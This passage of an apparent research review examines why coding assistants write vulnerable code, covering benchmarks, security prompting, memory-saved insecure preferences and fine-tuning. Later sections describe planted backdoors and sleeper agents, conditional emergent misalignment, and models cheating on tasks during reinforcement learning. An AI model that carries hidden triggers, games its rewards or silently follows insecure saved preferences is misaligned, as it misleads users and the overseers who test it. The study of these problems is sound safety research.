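| Gemini, no preference | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% |
| Gemini, saved in memory | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Gemini, stated in the prompt | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% |

The assistants wrote vulnerable code somewhat more often when the preference was in memory, but the clearest difference was in their warnings. When the user stated the preference in the prompt, both assistants usually followed it and pointed out the risk. When the preference came from memory, they also followed it, but they warned of the risk only slightly more often than usual. ChatGPT mentioned the memory in only 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%, so the user has little chance of noticing why the code is unsafe. The researchers tested these assistants in the summer of 2025, and both have newer models now.

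Saving a different insecure preference, or a vaguer version of the original, never overwrote the original. Saving a preference that directly contradicted the original replaced it every time in ChatGPT. Gemini kept both preferences, but its code then became about as safe as it had been with no saved preference.

Screening preferences before saving them worked better. Chen, Cheng and colleagues had a language model check each new entry for insecure coding advice. It caught all 57 risky entries in their test and took 1.5 to 3 seconds per entry.

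## Is it enough to tell a model to write secure code?

A one-sentence request for secure code can almost double how often a current coding agent writes a program that both works and withstands attack. Even then, the agent fails more often than it succeeds on tasks where human programmers have made security mistakes. Such requests have little effect on some older models.

### When nobody mentions security

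People who ask a model for code usually describe what the program should do and don't mention security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in this situation. It used 150 vulnerabilities: 115 published flaws in open-source projects and 35 that security experts adapted from their own companies' Java code. The researchers removed the code around each vulnerability and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description of only what the code should do. They made three tasks from each vulnerability by removing a function, whole files or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether attacks on it succeeded.

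The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that was both working and secure, for 25.1% of tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so least often, for 16.4%. Depending on the agent, 72% to 82% of working programs were therefore vulnerable.

Those odds don't apply to everyday programming, because every task comes from a place where someone had already written a vulnerability. For the open-source cases, the researchers also preferred large fixes in large projects. *SecureForge* gives a rough idea of ordinary use. In 203 Python tasks from real sessions with coding agents, the changes triggered a new warning from the static analyser Semgrep in 22 cases (11%). Static analysers miss many flaws, but most everyday tasks also give a model little opportunity to write one.

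Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's security-relevant completions were vulnerable. This is the most cited early figure, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It can't be compared directly with the newer figures because the tasks were much smaller.

In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a small difference in the code separated safe programs from unsafe ones. Agents had to write a service that connects storage to a server, using settings saved in a database. Four agents passed the settings to the operating system as a list of separate values. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 pasted them into one line of text for the command shell, so a stored path could contain a second command, which the server would run. The task description allowed either method, and both versions passed every functional test.

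The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts produced working, secure code. They almost never succeeded on server-side request forgery (2%), in which a visitor makes the server fetch something it shouldn't, or on exposure of private information (1%). Wu and colleagues point out that memory checks are local and that careful code includes them anyway. Preventing the other two depends on a policy that the description never stated, such as which addresses the server may contact.

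Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a similar split with a simpler test. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, had models complete 80 functions without mentioning security, then judged the results with its own scanner. Eleven recent models produced a secure version 56% of the time on average, compared with 55% in the first report of the series. The best recent model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, and the previous year's leader scored 72%, a difference of about three tasks. Models avoided SQL injection in 83% of cases but avoided log injection, where a visitor's text can forge entries in a program's log, in only 12%. Veracode's explanation is that passing a value as a parameter is always the safer way to write a query, but a single function often doesn't show whether the text it logs came from a visitor.

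Results for SQL injection also depend heavily on the task. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, only 24% of the working solutions to SQL injection tasks were secure, far below Veracode's 83%. The benchmark had only eight such vulnerabilities, all from real projects, and some may need more than placeholders, the standard remedy. A placeholder can stand for a name that a visitor types but not, for example, for the name of a database column. Models seem to have learned to write the textbook query safely, but not every query.

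Some of the failures may be memorised bugs. Wu and colleagues' security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. If recall of public code were the main problem, models should do better on the 35 vulnerabilities from private company code. Claude Fable 5 did, producing working and secure code on 34% of the private tasks and about 22% of the public ones. But the other five models did worse on the private tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 16% on them and about 27% on the public tasks. The comparison is rough because the private tasks are all in Java and include most of the request forgery cases, but memorised code clearly can't account for most of the failures.

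### A general request for security

Wu and colleagues reran four of the models, adding one sentence to every task to ask for a working implementation that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Without → with the reminder | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
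| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

Three models improved by 16 to 22 percentage points when reminded to write secure code, far more than chance would produce over 450 tasks, and almost all their working code still worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. Experts who read its failed attempts had found gaps in basic defences, such as checks that didn't check anything, so it may have been unable to act on the reminder.

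The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from stored data). Scores on request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. A model told only to "be secure" still has to work out which addresses the code should refuse and which data it should withhold.

*Broken by Default* is the main evidence that such instructions achieve little. Its average gain of four points comes from 50 prompts and five models, all older than those above:

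| Vulnerable programs | No security instruction | With security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| Average | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The average corresponds to 152 vulnerable programs out of 250 instead of 162. If the answers are independent, the data are consistent with anything from a small increase in flaws to a fall of about 12 percentage points. Even a 12-point fall would be smaller than the improvement in three of Wu and colleagues' four models.

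Telling models to write secure code helped somewhat with passwords and encryption but made essentially no difference to missing overflow checks in memory allocation. *Broken by Default* attributes the missing checks to the training data, but the models may also be leaving them out because the code is safe without them on most current machines. The paper's analysis tool allows the number of items to be any 32-bit value and proves that some value makes the size calculation wrap around in 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit computer, multiplying a 32-bit count by the size of an item normally doesn't wrap around. The researchers, who founded the company behind the tool, produced real faults in six of seven selected programs, but those seven covered several kinds of flaw and are too few to show which explanation is right.

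For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to build 28 small server applications in each of 14 web frameworks, 392 tasks in all, and then attacked the results. Without a security reminder, around half of the working programs were open to attack. A general instruction to follow security best practices considerably improved the results of three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The non-reasoning models did not improve significantly. This difference between types of model may explain much of the disagreement.

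Three of the five models in *Broken by Default*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, are non-reasoning models. Codex, an even older model, improved only a little when a comment told it to write correct code. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, ran recent models at the highest reasoning effort available. A model with room to reason can turn "be secure" into a list of specific dangers before it writes anything, which a model that starts writing at once has less opportunity to do. Reasoning can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran at its highest reasoning effort and gained almost nothing.

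### Naming the weakness

A general reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. Vero and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed and described every type of weakness they would test for. This prompt gave the highest share of programs that both worked and were secure for every model they tried it on. They treat it as an upper limit on what prompting can achieve, because a real developer rarely knows all the dangers in advance.

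The longer prompt also generally reduced the number of programs that worked, possibly because secure programs tend to need more code, which gives a model more chances to break something. One task was to write a calculator that receives a sum such as `1 + 2*3` as text and returns the answer. Python's built-in `eval` function does this in one line, but it also runs any other code that a visitor sends. The open model Qwen2.5 72B used `eval` when the prompt didn't mention security, but wrote a small evaluator that accepts only arithmetic when given security instructions. Across the models, secure calculators were about 15% longer than insecure ones, and secure programs in general were about 6% longer.

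The model could evidently write a safe calculator but didn't until the prompt mentioned security. Vero and colleagues saw the same in a few other applications, including a message board and a logging service. Models that had written mostly insecure versions wrote almost only secure ones when given a reminder.

Naming the weakness helped much less in large existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer's first version of each feature contained a vulnerability. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and a typical solution changes 175 lines. The researchers compared three instructions using one agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Even the basic prompt contained a general security reminder.

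| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the weakness in the prompt raised the number of working and secure solutions from 22 to 28. With one attempt per task, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Either way, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were still vulnerable to the type of flaw named in the prompt.

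When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, the share of its working code that was secure rose by 40% (from 21% to 29%), but the share of its solutions that worked fell by 12%. Overall, solutions that were both working and secure increased by 23%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and overlooked ordinary requirements. It also predicted the weaknesses poorly. It listed about seven types per task, when on average only about one was correct, and still missed a third or more of the correct ones.

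Naming a weakness in a prompt may not be enough for a model to work out what to change. In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. Its version returned immediately for accounts with no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses and work out which usernames exist. A secure version runs a dummy check that takes as long as a real one. A warning about "timing differences" helps only if the model identifies which branch of the function is too fast.

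The SusVibes security scores may also be slightly too low. Wu and colleagues looked at one of its published Django tests and found that it checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so it could fail an equally safe solution that works differently. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended too much on the original code. Any such tests that remain would lower the scores in all three rows of the table and probably wouldn't change the comparison much.

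In *SecureForge*, models still wrote flawed Python code 23% of the time when the prompt asked for secure production code. The researchers chose the 250 prompts for their tendency to produce flaws, so this figure, too, is probably higher than it would be in normal use. *SecureForge* says its strictest standard prompt included information about the weakness under test, but the published instruction mentions only "CWE static analysis" and names no weakness. The result is therefore better evidence about general requests for secure code than about requests that name a specific weakness.

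The same study used a search to find more effective instructions. The search started with a generic system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In each round, the model wrote programs with the current prompt, Semgrep checked them, and a second model used the warnings to revise the prompt. After many rounds, the best prompts reduced the rate of flawed programs by up to 48%, while the share that passed functional tests stayed about the same. These prompts also helped on the tasks from real coding sessions, which the search had not used. The search cost about $150 per model.

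As in the data-cleaning experiment, the gain may be limited to the patterns that Semgrep detects. Code injection and missing login checks didn't improve. Still, the search changed only the wording of the prompt, not the model's weights, so prompting alone must be able to prevent a good part of these flaws.

### Recognising flaws in review

If a model can detect flaws in its own code, asking it to review the code might work better than asking it to write securely. The models in *Broken by Default* caught 78.7% of their own flaws, though that figure is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Models that caught more of their flaws also didn't respond better to the security instruction. Llama caught 82% of its flaws but produced slightly more flaws when told to write secure code, while GPT-4o caught the smallest share (67%) and improved by eight points.

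The agents that had copied flaws from the surrounding project give stronger evidence, because they named the specific flaw about 70% of the time.

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which an agent must both find and repair the flaws in a whole project. Models generated the 353 test projects, which contain planted flaws and have a median length of about 1,000 lines. Of the nine models tested, the best, GLM-5.3, fully succeeded on 28.33% of the projects.

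That sounds much worse than 70% or 79%, but a project counted only if the agent fixed every flaw and broke nothing, and the projects had 3.6 flaws each on average. If an agent fixes each flaw independently with probability $r$, its chance of full success is about $r^{3.6}$. Solving for the best result gives

$$r = 0.283^{1/3.6} \approx 0.70$$

An agent that repairs 70% of individual flaws would therefore score about 28%. The close match with the other studies is partly luck, because flaws in one project aren't independent and some attempts will have failed for other reasons. Still, an agent with a low score could be fairly good at recognizing single flaws. Review by the same model also isn't a complete safeguard, since a project with several flaws will usually keep at least one.

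More checking doesn't help unless it includes tests for attacks. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max took about twice as many steps per task as Claude Fable 5 and produced fewer secure programs. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but it never tested a malicious archive. The service passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests.

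A different model may catch what the first one missed. At least one of the six agents wrote a working and secure solution for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single agent. Reaching 44% would require picking the best solution for each task with hindsight, so a real reviewer would achieve less.

### A learned default or an unstated requirement?

These results have two possible explanations. Models may have learned in training to write insecure code by default, and prompting may barely change that. Or they may write it only because users don't ask for secure code. Both explanations could be partly true, because training could determine what a model does by default and a request could then change it.

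The gains with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max are the best evidence that models write some vulnerable code because the prompt doesn't ask for security. One sentence asking for it reduced the vulnerable share of their working code by a fifth to a third, with almost no loss of function, so these models could write many safe programs that they hadn't written unasked. The calculator and the optimised prompts in *SecureForge* also support this explanation.

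The evidence that models default to insecure code even when told to write secure code is weaker than it first appears. The memory allocation result in *Broken by Default* comes from older models and a strict definition of the flaw, and Wu and colleagues' reminder did improve memory safety in newer models' code. The SusVibes result is more troubling, because the agent usually failed even with the type of weakness identified. But a lack of skill in applying that information to a large project could also explain those failures, and might explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's too. The self-review results make it unlikely that the models simply lacked knowledge of the flaws, but they don't show that the models could have avoided them while getting everything else right.

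Measurements inside a model could help show whether it writes insecure code out of habit or from lack of skill. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. If these differed reliably between secure and insecure code as the model was writing it, the model would in some sense be distinguishing the two and writing the flaw anyway. Changing the activations and seeing the code change would show that the difference affects what the model writes. *Broken by Default* describes an earlier system, SVEN (2023), that trains a "security vector" to steer a model towards secure code. Such steering can show that a model's output is adjustable, but it can't show that the model already made the distinction, because the vector is itself trained on the task.

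For the flaws that depend on a policy, the requests may not have been precise enough. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks involved LocalAI, a program that runs AI models and can load their settings from an address that the user supplies. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server that the address pointed to. The official fix adds a single check that the file is inside the models folder. Neither "be secure" nor the name of the weakness includes that rule. A request that did, such as "never read a file outside the models folder", would be a much stronger test than any of these reminders of whether the agents fail because the requirement is unstated.

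## Why can insecure habits survive ordinary fine-tuning?

After pretraining, developers had fine-tuned the assistants in the prompting tests on example requests and answers (instruction tuning) and then used reinforcement learning. The assistants still wrote a lot of vulnerable code when nobody mentioned security. This later training covers every subject that users ask about, so few of its examples involve a given insecure habit. Its rewards may also fail to penalize hidden flaws, and its examples may contain flaws.

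### Examples that never touch the habit

Take again the model that pastes the visitor's name into 30% of its database lookups. Write $q$ for that probability and $s = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for its log-odds. One fine-tuning step on an example $x$ moves the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on $x$. With a step size of $\eta$, the effect on the lookup is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta s \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

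The product of the two gradients measures how much the lookup and the example depend on the same weights. If the example is a request for a poem, the product is probably close to zero and $q$ stays near 30%, whereas training on a safe lookup lowers $s$.

Even relevant examples correct the habit more slowly as it shrinks. The loss on a safe lookup is $-\log(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is $q$. When $q$ has fallen from 30% to 3%, the gradient from each safe example is therefore a tenth as large.

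An experiment with planted behaviours fits this account fairly well. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) gave two 4-billion-parameter models backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Depending on the version, the model insulted the user, refused a harmless request or wrote a secret key into its code, where anyone reading the program can find it. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, either unchanged or with the trigger added to every prompt.

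| Share of triggered prompts that produced the planted behaviour | Before | After 100 ordinary examples | After the same examples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 100% | 0–23% | 0–1% |
| Refusal | 98–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% |
| Secret key in code | 99% | 95–99% | 84–92% |

The examples with the trigger almost eliminated the insult and the refusal, but the key still appeared in most programs, probably because the examples were general instructions and the key appeared only in answers to coding requests. This mismatch can't explain everything, because ordinary examples without the trigger removed most of the insults but hardly any of the refusals. A hundred examples is very few by commercial standards, and a fixed key is more like a memorised bug than an insecure habit.

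### Rewards that miss the flaw

In reinforcement learning, the training software raises the probability of answers that score well. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and that the pasted and safe lookups pass with probabilities $R_p$ and $R_s$. The average reward is $J = qR_p + (1-q)R_s$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = q(1-q)(R_p - R_s)$$

If both versions always pass, the slope is zero and training favors neither. The version that pastes input into the query might even pass slightly more often, because placeholder symbols differ between database systems and models sometimes use the wrong one. Training would then make the unsafe form more common. A single test with a customer called O'Brien could reverse this, because the apostrophe breaks the pasted query. But a page that shows any invoice to anyone who guesses its number would pass every test in which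 visitors request only their own invoices.

*SoK* points out that most coding benchmarks score programs by whether they pass hidden tests, and argues that a model can score better while writing more exploitable code. CodeRL, one of the training methods it reviews, uses rewards from running the code. These points give a reason to expect the problem but don't measure it. A direct test would compare a model's flaw rate before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based only on whether the code works.

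The indirect evidence is consistent with the argument but weak. The average share of secure code in Veracode's tests has barely risen since its first report, while models have become much better at programming. But those were different models with different pretraining. Reinforcement learning may also have made reasoning models better at writing safe code on request without changing what they write by default, an improvement that Veracode's averages don't show. In BaxBench, security instructions helped mainly the reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning.

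### Flaws in the tuning examples

Fine-tuning moves a model towards the habits in its examples. If 20% of the lookups in the tuning data paste the name in, a model that starts out doing so 30% of the time would still do so 20% of the time, even after unlimited training on them. *SoK* warns that the examples used to teach models to translate code between programming languages can pass on unsafe practices, such as insecure cryptography and unchecked errors. In Improta and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on uncleaned functions left the number of security issues almost unchanged.

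Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples can lead a model to write secure code. A few hundred safe examples kept Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues' small models from writing vulnerable code, without any special security method. But the examples closely matched the test tasks, which is seldom true of general instruction tuning.

### Training on unrelated text

In the *SoK* experiment, fine-tuning on internet comments led both a general-purpose Llama model (8 billion parameters) and a Qwen coding model (32 billion) to write less secure code. Some versions were trained on toxic comments and others on harmless ones. Each version then wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems five times, and the analysers Bandit and Pylint checked the code. Harmless comments raised the rate of vulnerabilities by 16% in relative terms and toxic comments by 34%, while the code passed its tests at least as often as before.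 The increase grew with longer training, reaching 30.9% for Llama and 24.2% for Qwen after eight passes through the data.

HumanEval is poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities because its short puzzles rarely involve a database, a password or a network. The researchers switched off several Pylint warnings unrelated to security, but some of the remaining warnings may have been trivial. The statistical tests seem to compare repeated evaluations of the same tuned models. If so, they can't rule out chance differences between training runs.

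The results suggest that unrelated fine-tuning can disturb a model's coding habits without correcting them, and that functional tests won't reveal the damage. This is consistent with the approximation above. Two gradients are rarely exactly perpendicular, so each update can have a small side effect on those habits, and thousands of these effects can add up.

### A thin layer over the old behaviour

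A habit can also disappear from a model's output while remaining in its weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for this in models simple enough to analyze internally. They trained a small model to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one.

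A model that had hardly ever counted *b* before seems to have taken this shortcut. It did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* but ruined its new answers. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper. Retraining on the original task restored the old ability in at most about 3,000 steps, while a model that had never specialised in that task needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step). Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too, so fine-tuning doesn't always just add a wrapper.

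The researchers also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them in six ways to leave out plot twists. They trained a comparison model only on stories without twists. A classifier found twists in 12% of the comparison model's stories and 12% of those from the two most thoroughly corrected models. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two corrected models reached 56% and 44%, and the comparison model reached 31%. These percentages look like counts out of 16 stories, in which case the gap between 44% and 31% would be only two stories. The training loss is better evidence. For the corrected models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

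A wrapper on the lookup habit might be a rule like "use placeholders when the request looks like the tuning examples". The model would then write safe queries in a chat window but might go back to pasting input into them when it edits an old file. We can't tell from these small 2023 models how often this happens in a commercial coding assistant.

### Sleeper agents and attempts to repeat them

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, provided the best-known evidence from large models. The researchers planted harmful behaviours that appeared only with a trigger, including writing vulnerable code. These behaviours survived the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and training against prompts that brought out bad behaviour.

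Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. A post on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports that several other researchers had failed to create backdoors that survive ordinary safety tuning. In the post's own replication, two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, repeated a hostile phrase when the trigger appeared. The replicators built five versions, varying the model and how they planted the behaviour. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

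Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions. Training on pirate answers removed it, or nearly so, from four. One version, built on the smaller model, resisted both. The replicators used unusually high learning rates, which also made the models lose some general ability. But they removed backdoors from three models built by other people using only ordinary helpful answers, and those models lost little ability. *Sleeper Agents* had reported that a backdoor lasted longer if the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, but the replicators found the opposite in the Llama models.

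Some of the apparent cures had only suppressed the behaviour. When the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the hostile phrase came back. In some runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the phrase disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. This would be expected if fine-tuning had put a wrapper over the backdoor, but the replicators didn't look inside the models to check, and they say they don't know why the phrase returned.

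Planted behaviours can therefore outlast safety training, but they don't do so reliably. Insecure habits from pretraining may be easier to correct because they appear without a special trigger, so training on ordinary coding examples can target them. But they may also be harder to correct because the model learned them from a vast number of examples rather than a short course of fine-tuning.

### Remedies that work only in some contexts

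Training on insecure code can affect more than the code a model writes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions were worded to suggest a coding task. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned.

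Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that this damage was easy to repair. Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data restored normal behaviour, and mixing good data with the bad reduced the effect. Dubiński and colleagues tested both remedies, using helpful and harmless conversations as the good data. They asked their questions plainly, then again with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

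| GPT-4o trained on | Harmful answers to plain questions | Harmful answers in the Python format |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| A mixture with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data made the models look safe on plain questions, but more than a fifth of their answers were still harmful in the Python format. GPT-4.1 did worse, with 31.2% and 43.3% harmful answers for the two mixtures. Training on a mixture encourages this split because the model can match all of its training data by behaving badly in contexts that resemble the insecure examples and well everywhere else.

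The result for good data added afterwards mostly supports OpenAI's finding. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten harmful answers in 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the repair was nearly complete. The comparison suggests that good data works better after the bad data than alongside it, though the two experiments also used different amounts of good and bad data.

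More bad behaviour seems to survive training in a more realistic case. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents. The safety training evidently worked best in the situations it covered.

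*Conditional misalignment* also examines inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, to keep the model from adopting it in general. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code in this way still gave harmful answers when their instructions contained innocent phrases, such as a request to be honest. In other experiments, with false trivia answers instead of insecure code, training a model on its own answers or on written reasoning usually reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

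These figures count harmful answers to general questions, not vulnerable programs. A model could stop giving harmful advice and still write insecure code. But the way the remedies failed is relevant to insecure habits, because a developer who tested only plain questions would have missed most of the remaining harmful answers.

### Clean data that strengthens bad data

Adding clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples that all contained a trigger and came from a source with an unusual trait, such as always answering in German. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these examples alone. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. In another experiment, the bad examples showed a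 model gaming the criteria for its tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed about the same as in the untuned model.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. When every example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can link the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor of the trait. Consistent with this, general instruction data that didn't resemble the task had a much weaker effect or none.

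The experiments used constructed data, two small language models and a simple image classifier. None of the experiments tested insecure code, pretraining or a large model. Earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review found that clean data weakened planted behaviours, had little effect on them or confined them to the trigger, so clean data probably doesn't usually strengthen them.

An outdated framework or a careless coding style could act as the trigger for flaws that nobody planted. If most unsafe queries in the training data come with such a cue, adding well-written queries could teach a model to write safely in tidy projects while it still pastes names into queries in old ones. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this. Testing it would require measuring a model's flaw rate in both kinds of project, before and after adding the clean code.

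## Does fine-tuning aimed at security remove the habits?

Security fine-tuning uses examples that all involve a risky choice, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely does. For the types of weakness it covers, it raised the share of secure code written by small open models from about 60% to about 90%. It helps much less with other types of weakness. Most of the tests behind these figures did not check whether the secure code worked.

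### Steering a frozen model

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which adds a prefix to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The prefix is a short sequence of learned vectors that the model processes as if they were the start of its context. Training adjusts only these vectors, which add about 0.1% to the number of parameters.

The training data was 803 pairs of functions from GitHub, each pair showing a function before and after a security fix. The pairs covered nine CWE types in Python, C and C++. The researchers checked the fixes by hand, because many commits that look like security fixes also change unrelated code. Training on an unchecked set 19 times as large led to less secure code and more errors.

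SVEN learns one prefix for secure code and, for testing, another for vulnerable code. Training makes each prefix favour the secure or vulnerable version of the tokens that a fix changed, and widens the gap between the two prefixes' predictions. It penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities on all other tokens, to protect the model's ability to write working code.

One test asked for the item at a position that the user chooses in a list of three. The original model, CodeGen 2.7B, often checked only the upper limit, so a negative number would read memory outside the list. With the secure prefix, it nearly always checked both ends:

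```c
if (i < 3) return id_sequence[i];             // original model
if (i < 3 && i >= 0) return id_sequence[i];   // with the secure prefix
```

Across 18 such tasks, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, according to GitHub's static analyser CodeQL. The model's HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. Adding a comment that the following code was secure had no effect on the same model.

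SVEN uses a prefix to steer the model's habit of writing flawed code, but it doesn't remove the habit. The weights haven't changed, so the model will write the old flaws again without the prefix.

### Raising one token and lowering another

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) first tested four models with ordinary instruction tuning and found that they wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. Their method, SafeCoder, changes a model's weights by mixing security examples into the instruction tuning.

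Each example has an instruction $i$, a secure program $o^{\text{sec}}$ and an unsafe program $o^{\text{vul}}$. In one, the instruction asks for a function that generates an RSA encryption key, and the two programs differ only in the key's length, 2048 or 1024 bits. A mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that differ between the programs and 0 for the rest. The two loss terms are

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\text{sec}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}}, i)$$

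$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\left(1 - P(o_t^{\text{vul}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}}, i)\right)$$

The first raises the probability of 2048 and the second lowers that of 1024. (Some unlearning methods also push down unwanted outputs.)

The database lookup has only two forms to choose from, so the two terms are equivalent. If the pasted form has probability $q$, the safe one has probability $1-q$, and both losses equal $-\log(1-q)$. The terms differ when there are more options. Lowering the probability of a 1024-bit key also makes a 512-bit key slightly more likely, which is even less secure. The first term counteracts this by raising the probability of the right answer.

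The mask matters because the fixes change only about 9% of a program's tokens on average. Without it, most of the training signal from the secure program would come from code unrelated to security, and the second term would teach the model to avoid good lines because they appear in an unsafe program. Removing the mask lowered the secure share for StarCoder 1B from 92.1% to 79.9%, and removing the second term lowered it to 87.0%.

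Good examples of security fixes were hard to find. He, Vero and colleagues started with 145 million GitHub commits and used a keyword search to narrow them to 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of those and confirmed 1,211 as security fixes, of which 465 remained after cleaning and rebalancing. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268 examples, covering 25 CWE types in six languages.

### Weaknesses missing from the training data

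The table compares SVEN with the original model, and SafeCoder with ordinary instruction tuning of the same model.

| | Secure code, trained types | Secure code, other types | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B | 59.1% → 92.3% | 53.4% → 77.1% (4 types); 49.1% → 57.3% (13 types) | 14.0% → 11.7% |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder 1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 61.4% → 57.4% | 20.4% → 19.4% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 49.3% → 50.4% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
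| SafeCoder, Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9% → 90.9% | 63.3% → 62.8% | 48.3% → 46.1% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral 7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 57.7% → 67.4% | 35.2% → 33.7% |

On average, SafeCoder improved these four models by 25 percentage points on the types of weakness in its training data and by less than 2 points on the others. Only Mistral improved noticeably on the other types. The models seem to have learned particular fixes and little general caution about security.

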